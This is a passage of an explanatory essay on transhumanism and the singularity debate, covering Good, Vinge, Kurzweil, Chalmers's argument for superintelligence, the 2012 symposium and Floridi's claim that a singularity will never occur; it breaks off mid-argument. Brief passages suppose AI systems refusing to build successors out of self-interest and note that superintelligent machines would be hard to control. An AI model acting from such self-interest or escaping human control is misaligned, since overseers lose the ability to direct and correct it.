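# Transhumanism and the claim that a technological singularity will never occur

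## Transhumanism and the meaning of "singularity"

Transhumanism is the view that human beings can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, for example to live longer or think better than they naturally could. The technological singularity is a predicted event in which machines become better than people at designing machines, each generation builds a more intelligent one, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. Many transhumanists expect a singularity, but several philosophers think they are mistaken, though these philosophers don't all dispute the same claim.

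Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, holds that the singularity is logically possible but will not happen. Daniel Andler, a French philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that artificial intelligence is progressing toward human intelligence. Michel Bitbol, a French philosopher of science who draws on phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), directs his criticism at artificial consciousness. Of the three, only Floridi says the singularity will never happen. By contrast, David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that machines far more intelligent than any human will come unless something like a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it.

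### The word "transhumanism"

The word "transhumanism" predates the biologist Julian Huxley's use of it, though most accounts credit him with it and Corby (2024), in *An Innate Despair*, dates its first use to a book of his from 1957. Dounot (2020), in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, records a stray occurrence in 1900, when Bernard Pérez, writing in a French philosophical journal, listed an Italian philosopher's three hypotheses about the practical sciences as a naturalism, a humanism and a "transhumanism", and left the last undefined. In May 1939 the French engineer Jean Coutrot used the word for a programme. He thought that humanity, having transformed its surroundings, could now use its new powers on itself to speed up its own evolution towards higher human types. Dounot detests transhumanism, and arranges the initials of its five supposed ideological sources to spell PESTE,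 French for "plague". But his hostility gives him no motive to favour one inventor of the word over another, and he relies here on earlier work by Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti.

Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture and popularised it in 1957. It was his name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself if it wishes, with "man remaining man", by realising new possibilities of its own nature. Once enough people held this belief, he wrote, the species would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's.

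Later transhumanists cared less about man remaining man. In the 1970s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who wrote as FM-2030, wanted to replace the body's animal organs with implants that feel no pain. The philosopher Max More wrote an Extropian manifesto that helped to shape the modern movement. In a passage Corby quotes, More defines transhumanists as those who see human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway, without "any claim on our allegiance", and who think people can learn to reshape it in ways they value. The manifesto's first principle, perpetual progress, calls for greater intelligence and wisdom, an indefinite lifespan and an end to the biological and psychological limits on what a person can become. Neither Huxley's creed nor More's definition depends on machines that design machines.

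### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of the singularity has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. It gives no date for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines, and it comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

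In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

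Good states this argument in three sentences, and Chalmers explains why it repeats. A machine more intelligent than humans is a better designer than humans, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. That successor is more intelligent than its designer, just as the first machine was, so the same reasoning applies to it. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. The argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and the later dispute over whether machine self-improvement would speed up or level off starts from those questions.

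Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be a poor investment, but thought that people who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

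Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the name and the idea together. According to the entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first used the term on a panel in 1982 and first used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the idea its influential form. Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought such intelligence could arise from computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people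 and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

In the same essay, Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. People would then have very powerful hardware that they could not develop further, because nobody had managed to automate the work of designing it. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

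The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity is Near* (2005). The book defines the singularity broadly, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition appears in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). In the questions and answers that accompany the book, Kurzweil comes closer to Good. He says that nonbiological intelligence will have access to its own design and will improve itself in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people can no longer follow. He sets the date at 2045, when he extrapolates that the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. An AI Impacts commentary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, questions why the billionfold mark, a point on a smooth curve, should count as the event when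 the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s already seem disruptive enough.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil shifted his emphasis, describing the singularity as the moment when people merge with AI by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He kept the date of about 2045, and he told Science Friday that since 1999 he had predicted that machines would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. His confidence comes from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. That is why, on his account, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it had in 2005. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that many of his earlier predictions missed their dates and that the new book does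 not satisfactorily explain why. Another difficulty is that the price of computation measures hardware, so a forecast about intelligence needs a further reason to think that cheaper computation will lead to it.

| Forecast | What would happen | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam, 1958 | Human affairs as we know them could not continue | No date | – |
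| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, leading to an intelligence explosion | "More probable than not" before the end of the twentieth century | Missed |
| Vinge, 1983 | Intelligences greater than our own | "Soon" | Too vague to judge |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | End of the 2020s, then 2045 | Both dates ahead |
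| Kurzweil, 2024 | Human-level AI, then a merger of people with AI | 2029, then about 2045 | Both dates ahead |

### Loose, core and strict senses

These writers predicted different things, and Chalmers sorts the uses of the word "singularity" by how much they assert. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Von Neumann's remark and Kurzweil's 2005 definition both fit this sense. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, as some quantities do at a mathematical singularity. Thorstad (2024) uses the word slightly differently, for the break in human history that an intelligence explosion would cause.

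The strict sense comes from combining Good's idea with a second one, the speed explosion. Chalmers credits the argument for it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and takes a compact version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. As long as the designers are human, two years of work take two calendar years, and computers are four times as fast after four years. Now give the job to machines that start at human speed and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. After *n* doublings the time elapsed, in years, is

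$$t_n = 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{2}{2^{\,n-1}} = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{n}}\right)$$

The sum approaches four but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *n* doublings, speed is 2ⁿ times the original. At those moments this equals 4/(4 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 4. Kurzweil's exponential curves also climb without limit, but they have a finite value on every date, which is why he can insist that his singularity is a metaphor and that rates of change will never become infinite.

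A speed explosion alone produces faster minds of the same quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever have a human insight. Chalmers therefore adds a second assumption, that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After ten generations the machines are about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start, with less than a day and a half of the four years left. Becoming 100 times as intelligent takes 49 generations, and the last would have to complete its design work in under a quarter of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physics prevents the process from continuing indefinitely, but argues that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could both go far beyond ours before reaching them.

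The significance of denying the singularity depends on which sense of the word is meant. Hardly anyone defends the strict sense as a forecast. The loose sense is difficult to deny, since new technology has had unforeseen consequences many times. Chalmers reserves the word for the core sense, and the claim that the singularity will never occur is most worth debating when it refers to an intelligence explosion that ends far above the human level.

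### Enhancement without an explosion

Transhumanism and belief in the singularity are easy to separate, though Kurzweil's merger of people with AI makes them look like one doctrine. Corby's list of enhancement methods includes drugs, genetic modification and devices such as cochlear implants. Doctors already use these as treatments, and transhumanists would use them to make healthy people better than well. Someone can want all of that and believe that no machine will ever design its own successor. Coutrot and Huxley wanted enhancement before Good published his argument.

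A person can also expect a singularity without being a transhumanist. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also saw that it might make the race redundant. Vinge counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes, and perhaps not the most frightening. Someone who believes them and wants human nature left alone has good reason to fear the singularity, and that fear gives them no reason to embrace transhumanism. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguishes a singularity of superintelligent machines, which people often fear, from one of superintelligent posthumans, which they usually hope for. He blames much of the confusion in the debate on writers who mix them up.

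The two ideas overlap in human enhancement. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building an artificial one from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. If enhanced people enhanced their successors further, and each generation was quicker and cleverer than the last, that would also be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's later *The Singularity: A Reply* is worded broadly enough to include this, since it refers to "intelligent systems" and not only to machines. Most of the transhumanist programme would still stand if it were proved that no explosion will ever happen, but Kurzweil's version would be weakened far more.

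The singularity is also distinct from human-level AI, uploading and machine consciousness. Human-level AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, would be a step towards the singularity, and Kurzweil expects it sixteen years earlier. Uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer, and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Good wondered whether a machine could feel pain, but his argument did not depend on the answer. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any experience. Showing that machines cannot be conscious would therefore not by itself rule out a singularity.

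### Naturalism

Naturalism underlies many of these disagreements. It is the view that the mind is part of the natural world and can be studied with the methods of the natural sciences. A naturalist would explain memory in terms of brains, bodies and their surroundings, and would not treat any part of the mind as beyond the reach of science. Transhumanists often reason from a similar view. Corby quotes Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association, as arguing that if human beings consist of matter under the same physical laws as everything else, it should in principle be possible to manipulate human nature as we manipulate external objects. Chalmers starts from the related idea that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.

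The qualifier "in principle" is important in Bostrom's sentence. The weather also obeys natural laws, but nobody can create a hurricane on demand. Similarly, a naturalist can accept that the brain is a law-governed system and still doubt that people will ever understand it well enough to build its equal, or that such a system would go on to build something better.

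## Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will come

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued against the naturalist's doubts that people will build a machine equal to the human brain and that such a machine would build something better. He set out his argument in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and accept the consequences of denying it.

The premises use three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

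1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be a reasonable guess for the later steps. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at over one half. He gave little weight to forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

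A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war that set technology back would count, as would a worldwide decision to abandon the research, but lacking the capacity would not. If Chalmers had counted every obstacle as a defeater, he would have concluded only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which nobody could dispute. His narrower definition commits him to the claim that human beings will be able to start the process within centuries. His conclusion is still conditional, so someone who expects a permanent ban on AI research can accept all three premises and consistently say that the singularity will never occur.

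### Two arguments for human-level AI

The main argument for the first premise is that people could copy the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In Chalmers's argument, emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that every other organ seems to be a system of law-governed parts, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. To show that people will be able to emulate it, he relies on two further claims, that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes and that a close enough simulation of those processes will emulate any machine. These claims imply that emulation is possible in principle. His claim that it will happen "before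 long" has weaker support because it depends on the general progress of science and technology, though he sees no sign of a limit to that progress.

Some philosophers deny that any computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense, so if the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers could use them too. He sees little evidence that anything nonphysical helps drive human behaviour, but he does not consider the question settled.

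John Searle and Ned Block, two American philosophers of mind, raise a different objection, that a machine could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument does not require him to refute them. For this purpose, he defines intelligence entirely in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. A machine that cures diseases and designs better machines is then intelligent even if it has no inner life. Searle and Block could accept that such a machine will exist and still deny that it thinks.

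This stipulation makes the argument harder to criticize, because a critic who says that machines lack understanding or experience must also explain what a machine without them could not do. But the conclusion leaves open whether a superintelligence would have a mind.

The other argument for human-level AI starts from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument in which evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic must then either say where the luck or miracle came in, or accept this description and explain why people could never do the same, which is hard to do.

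Neither argument shows which method will succeed. Chalmers listed four: emulating a brain, evolving programs through variation and selection, writing the program by hand, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities through training. The only one he doubted was writing the program by hand. He admitted that every method had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the pioneers' many failed predictions were a reason for caution.

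### From human level to superintelligence

Whether AI would lead to AI+ depends on how people make it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, AI+ follows almost by definition. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. As he points out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. His main argument for AI relies on emulation, so it doesn't directly support the step to AI+. He answers that emulated brains could run on faster hardware, work in large clusters and help researchers understand how thinking works, all of which would help people find an extendible method.

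That gap matters less in 2026 than it did in 2010. The most capable AI systems are now built with machine learning, a method Chalmers considered likely to be extendible, and developers have improved them repeatedly. Someone who thinks that AI can reach the human level but go no further has to believe either that humans happen to be about as intelligent as anything can be, or that their ability to create intelligence ends at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither idea very plausible.

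For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and exceeds AIₙ's intelligence by at least δ. If every machine in the series will produce the next one, absent defeaters, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then AI+ leads to AI++.

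Whether the steps lead to superintelligence depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Steps that are equal on one scale get smaller and smaller on a logarithmic version of it, so the same series of machines can satisfy the argument on one measure and fail it on another. Chalmers therefore accepts only measures that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of the human level, such as 100 times.

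The crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The steady gain of 10 per cent per generation in Chalmers's earlier example depends on it. Chalmers also considers gains that shrink from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5. If they keep halving, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

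Chalmers thought it more likely that the gains would grow. He argued that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. But Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing, so the example shows only that small differences in ability can matter a great deal in design, not whether they matter in the design of minds. Still, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of machines, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

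### The argument without a measure of intelligence

So far the argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing on which people, mice and machines can be ranked. Many researchers reject this, so Chalmers restates the argument in terms of particular abilities. He needs a self-amplifying ability G, for which he suggests programming, and an ability H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

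Let G(x) be the amount of the ability that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount it can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, on two conditions. Humans must be able to create a system with more G than they have themselves. And among the systems that descend from it, one with twice as much G as another must have at least twice as much G′, and likewise for every other ratio. Suppose that the best system humans can create, AI₁, has δ times as much G as humans do. Then AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times as much G as itself, and the same holds for each successor. If every system does what it can, and AI₀ now stands for humans,

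$$G(\mathrm{AI}_n) \ge \delta^{\,n}\,G(\mathrm{AI}_0), \qquad \delta > 1$$

If δ is 1.5, for example, G grows more than a hundredfold in twelve generations.

H does not have to rise in step with G, as long as, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. But better designers might be better at creating happy systems, in which case happiness could explode too.

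This version answers critics who deny that there is such a thing as intelligence. It still relies on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying ability. Whether programming, or anything else, meets that definition is a factual question, and Chalmers could say only that it was not unreasonable to think so.

### What could prevent a singularity

In Chalmers's analysis, a singularity requires an ability that amplifies itself, other abilities that increase with it, and systems that use the abilities they have. He calls the obstacles to these structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and defeaters, respectively, and admits that he has no knockdown argument against any of them.

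| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits in intelligence space | Human intelligence turns out to be near the maximum | Surprising if true, since evolution would have had to stop close to an upper limit |
| Structural: failure of takeoff | Greater intelligence is possible, but people cannot create it | Unlikely, given the arguments for AI and AI+ |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation improves on the last by less | Perhaps the most serious structural obstacle |
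| Correlation | Programming ability explodes, but the abilities people care about do not | An open question, though he expects enough of them to rise |
| Situational defeaters | War, an accident or a shortage of resources halts progress | He cannot exclude a disaster, but expects energy to suffice for many generations of AI+ |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines decide not to create successors, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely defeaters |

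Chalmers considers defeaters more serious than the other obstacles. As the event draws closer, people may not want to create AI+, or governments may prevent it by law, by controlling money or by force, although he doubts that they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because they concluded that it was against their interests. Chalmers takes this possibility more seriously than Good, who had dismissed a similar worry about a machine that feared for its job. A single AI+ that greatly valued building better machines might be enough to start an explosion, but earlier AI+ systems might keep that system under control.

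Rivalry between countries makes prevention harder. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, he asked whether the United States might try to stop such research because of its dangers. Most of the cadets and staff thought it would not, since holding back would only make another country more likely to develop superintelligence first.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on Chalmers's paper and published 26. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four authors or teams who endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, including Kurzweil, and about eleven who leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical: the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson. About seven were thoroughly sceptical, and Chalmers complained that only three of them had engaged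 with his arguments in detail. He left the philosopher Richard Brown, who had written about consciousness, out of the count. The journal had chosen the contributors, so the count doesn't show what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed.

The objection that moved Chalmers most came from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whom he had considered sympathetic. If intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets, everyone who wonders about its origin will still live on one of them and look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. We would therefore observe our own existence whether intelligence is easy to evolve or almost impossible, so our existence is poor evidence that engineers could repeat the process.

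Chalmers had two partial answers. He was fairly sympathetic to the "self-indication assumption", which holds that our existence favours hypotheses that imply more intelligent beings, and so favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. He also agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, and this kind of selection does not undermine that evidence. But he conceded that selection effects and the complexity of evolutionary history raised doubts, and these were enough for him to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

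Chalmers's case then rested mainly on the emulation argument. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time available. Chalmers replied with a rough timetable, which he meant to be conservative but admitted was guesswork. He thought scientists would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. The timetable runs to about 2300, which fits his phrase "within centuries" but does little to support his better-than-even odds of human-level AI before 2100.

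Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each machine to exceed the last by at least a fixed δ. His logic was right, but a definition cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. Chalmers conceded that McDermott could still question the premise that someone will. He also argued that even if AI+ were close to the limit of intelligence, hundreds of such systems running fast enough might do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years, which would be very close to superintelligence.

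The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and that a series beginning with ordinary AI will therefore never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, which may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein.

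Hanson, one of the milder sceptics, thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and Chalmers calculated that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points. That might amount to AI+, but it falls well short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Dennett, another mild sceptic, objected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on human beings. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still be enormously significant.

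Prinz drew on Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He reasoned that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are probably simulating us. He thought they would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them and collect the statistics afterwards, so most simulated people would pose little danger. Prinz also thought that people might destroy themselves through disease or weapons. Either catastrophe would be a defeater, so Prinz could be right about the future without refuting Chalmers's argument.

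Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody in the symposium concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it. He did pass on a parody from a teacher who had heard him speak at Berkeley. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, because training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers suggested that the reasoning fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and because human brains have limits. Believers in the intelligence explosion can reply that machines differ from pupils in both respects, but they then have to give evidence for it.

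### Dennett in 2019 and language models since

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains the transcript of a conversation between Chalmers and Dennett. Chalmers said that superintelligence was possible but would not arrive within twenty or fifty years. He did not expect AI to come near general human intelligence in the next twenty years either, and his answer on whether it would this century was "maybe".

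Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in this, although he would have put the emphasis elsewhere. He pointed out that many possible things will never exist, such as a bridge across the Atlantic, which would cost too much and serve no sensible purpose. He considered conscious AI possible in principle but said "we're not going to see it". He said the world already has plenty of conscious agents and artificial ones would not be as good. This resembles Bowden's reply to Good, that it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Dennett thought people should build intelligent tools and leave decisions to human beings who can take responsibility for them. In Chalmers's terms, people who follow that advice supply a motivational defeater, so Dennett's prediction is compatible with the 2010 argument.

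The two men disagreed about whether people would follow that advice. Chalmers pointed to navigation software, which only suggested routes until Tesla let the car follow them itself. He expected armies and financial firms to remove people from decisions in the same way, because machines would be faster. Dennett replied that if such pressures made autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", but he thought it was a long way off. He said that turning IBM's question-answering system Watson into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work, and that nobody knew how to do it. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may still not be colleagues in Dennett's sense, since he required a colleague to be morally responsible for its decisions, but Chalmers has so far been closer to the truth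 about the incentives to automate.

Chalmers's view of the pace of AI changed with language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) wrote that their range of abilities was impressive but not yet at the human level, and compared their performance in conversation to that of a sophisticated child. As in 2010, he kept intelligence separate from consciousness. In WashU's *Q&A*, an interview with Washington University in St. Louis, he called them the first systems that anyone could seriously compare with human-level intelligence. He had tested them by asking, among other questions, whether the difference between a difference in degree and a difference in kind is itself one of degree or of kind. He said the latest models answered it better than many professional philosophers might, though he wondered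 whether they had trained on his earlier attempts. Randall (2026) reported in *David Chalmers delivers 40th Selfridge Lecture* that by February 2026 Chalmers was describing AI as a new case of "serious intelligence", where previously humans had been the only case.

In June 2026, Chalmers said more about the pace of progress on MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), an episode of the American journalist Chris Hayes's podcast. In the transcript by ry (2026), *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, he recalls that as a student he would have said human-level AI might take a hundred years. AI had progressed much faster over the past fifteen years than he expected, and people were now asking whether human-level AI could arrive within five. He judged AI systems at least as good as an average human at mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not yet as good as the very best.

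These remarks fit badly with two of his earlier judgements. In 2019 he ruled out anything near general human intelligence for twenty years, but seven years later he was comparing AI favourably with graduate students. In 2010 he played down the importance of hardware, but he later told Hayes that the neural networks behind the 2012 breakthrough had much the same basic architecture as older ones and differed mainly in computing power. Good expected human-level machines too early, but the evidence so far suggests that Chalmers expected them too late.

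When asked whether AI would eventually equal or surpass the best humans at many of these tasks, Chalmers answered "definitely yes" and mentioned no defeaters, according to ry's transcript. If he is right, his first two premises are true or very nearly true, depending on how many tasks a machine must master to count as AI+. The step to AI++ still depends on the proportionality thesis. In 2010 he declined to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, but in 2026 he told Hayes that machines more intelligent than people would be very difficult to control and that he found it hard to be optimistic.

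## The difference between "impossible" and "will never happen"

Saying that something will never happen is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible, because many possible things never happen. Floridi (2022) complains in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that people overlook this difference when they discuss the singularity. He accepts that "True AI", his name for machines that are intelligent in the full sense, is logically possible because it involves no contradiction. He compares it to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which is also possible but "is not going to happen".

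Floridi's position hardened between 2015 and 2022. In 2015, his *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* called true AI "utterly implausible" but did not say "never". In 2022, he criticised experts who say only "not yet" or "not for a long time". He argued that if a killer robot like the Terminator were merely a long way off, people should panic immediately. That is a reason to hope for "never", but not evidence for it. He also qualified his claim with "to the best of our knowledge", which makes it a judgement on present evidence rather than a proof.

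### Four senses of "possible"

"Possible" has at least four senses that matter here. Each example in the table fails the requirement in its own row but meets those in the rows above.

| Sense | Requirement | Example that fails it | Floridi on true AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | It involves no contradiction | A married bachelor | Meets the requirement |
| Compatibility with physical law | No law of nature forbids it | A spaceship that travels faster than light | Names no law that forbids it |
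| Technical feasibility | People know how to do it and have the means | A crewed flight to another star with today's technology | Nobody knows how to begin |
| Probability | The evidence makes it reasonably likely | A shuffled pack of cards that ends up in perfect order | "Utterly implausible" |

A singularity could be possible in all four of these senses and still never occur, so the claim that it will never occur does not imply that it is impossible in any of them. But anyone who makes the claim needs a reason, and since Floridi accepts that a singularity is logically possible and cites no physical law against it, his reason has to come from feasibility or probability.

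Feasibility changes as technology improves. Nobody could have flown to the Moon in 1900, but astronauts landed there in 1969. To conclude "never" from "infeasible", Floridi would have to show that the obstacle is permanent.

A low probability in any one century is also weak support for "never", because the chance of a singularity happening at least once grows over many centuries. Suppose the chance were 1 per cent in every century, regardless of what had happened before. The chance that none had occurred after *n* centuries would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. This assumes that people survive and keep trying for that long, which they may not. Even so, a 1 per cent chance per century would justify saying "probably not soon" rather than "never".

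### The Four Horsemen

Floridi calls people who believe in true AI and in Good's intelligence explosion "Singularitarians", and he attributes three dogmas to them: that artificial ultraintelligence is coming, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people alive today must either prevent it or make sure it is benign. In 2015 he worded the first dogma as the belief that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. In 2022 he widened it to "likely or at least not impossible". Read literally, the wider version includes Floridi, who also thinks ultraintelligence is not impossible. But his objection is that Singularitarians treat a bare logical possibility as a serious prospect.

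Apart from extrapolations of computing power, he discusses three ways in which they do this. One is to warn of what would happen if ultraintelligence arrived. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Floridi, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, a newspaper article, replied that Hawking was right, but that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The argument runs:

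1. If ultraintelligent machines appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble.
2. If the Four Horsemen appeared, humanity would be in even deeper trouble.
3. The truth of premise 2 is no reason to expect the Horsemen.
4. So the truth of premise 1 is no reason to expect ultraintelligent machines.

This is correct, because a conditional can be true even if its first half never comes true. It is a good reply to anyone who offers the danger of ultraintelligence as evidence that it is coming, but Chalmers does not argue that way. His first premise, that there will be AI, is not a conditional, and he supports it with the emulation and evolutionary arguments. Floridi's article discusses neither argument.

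### Russell's teapot

Singularitarians also say that ultraintelligence *could* develop. Floridi agrees, but he points out how little "could" may mean. "I could be sick tomorrow" is worth taking seriously from someone who already feels unwell. "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being" is free of contradiction too, and nobody need act on it. He then borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Floridi's use of it amounts to this argument:

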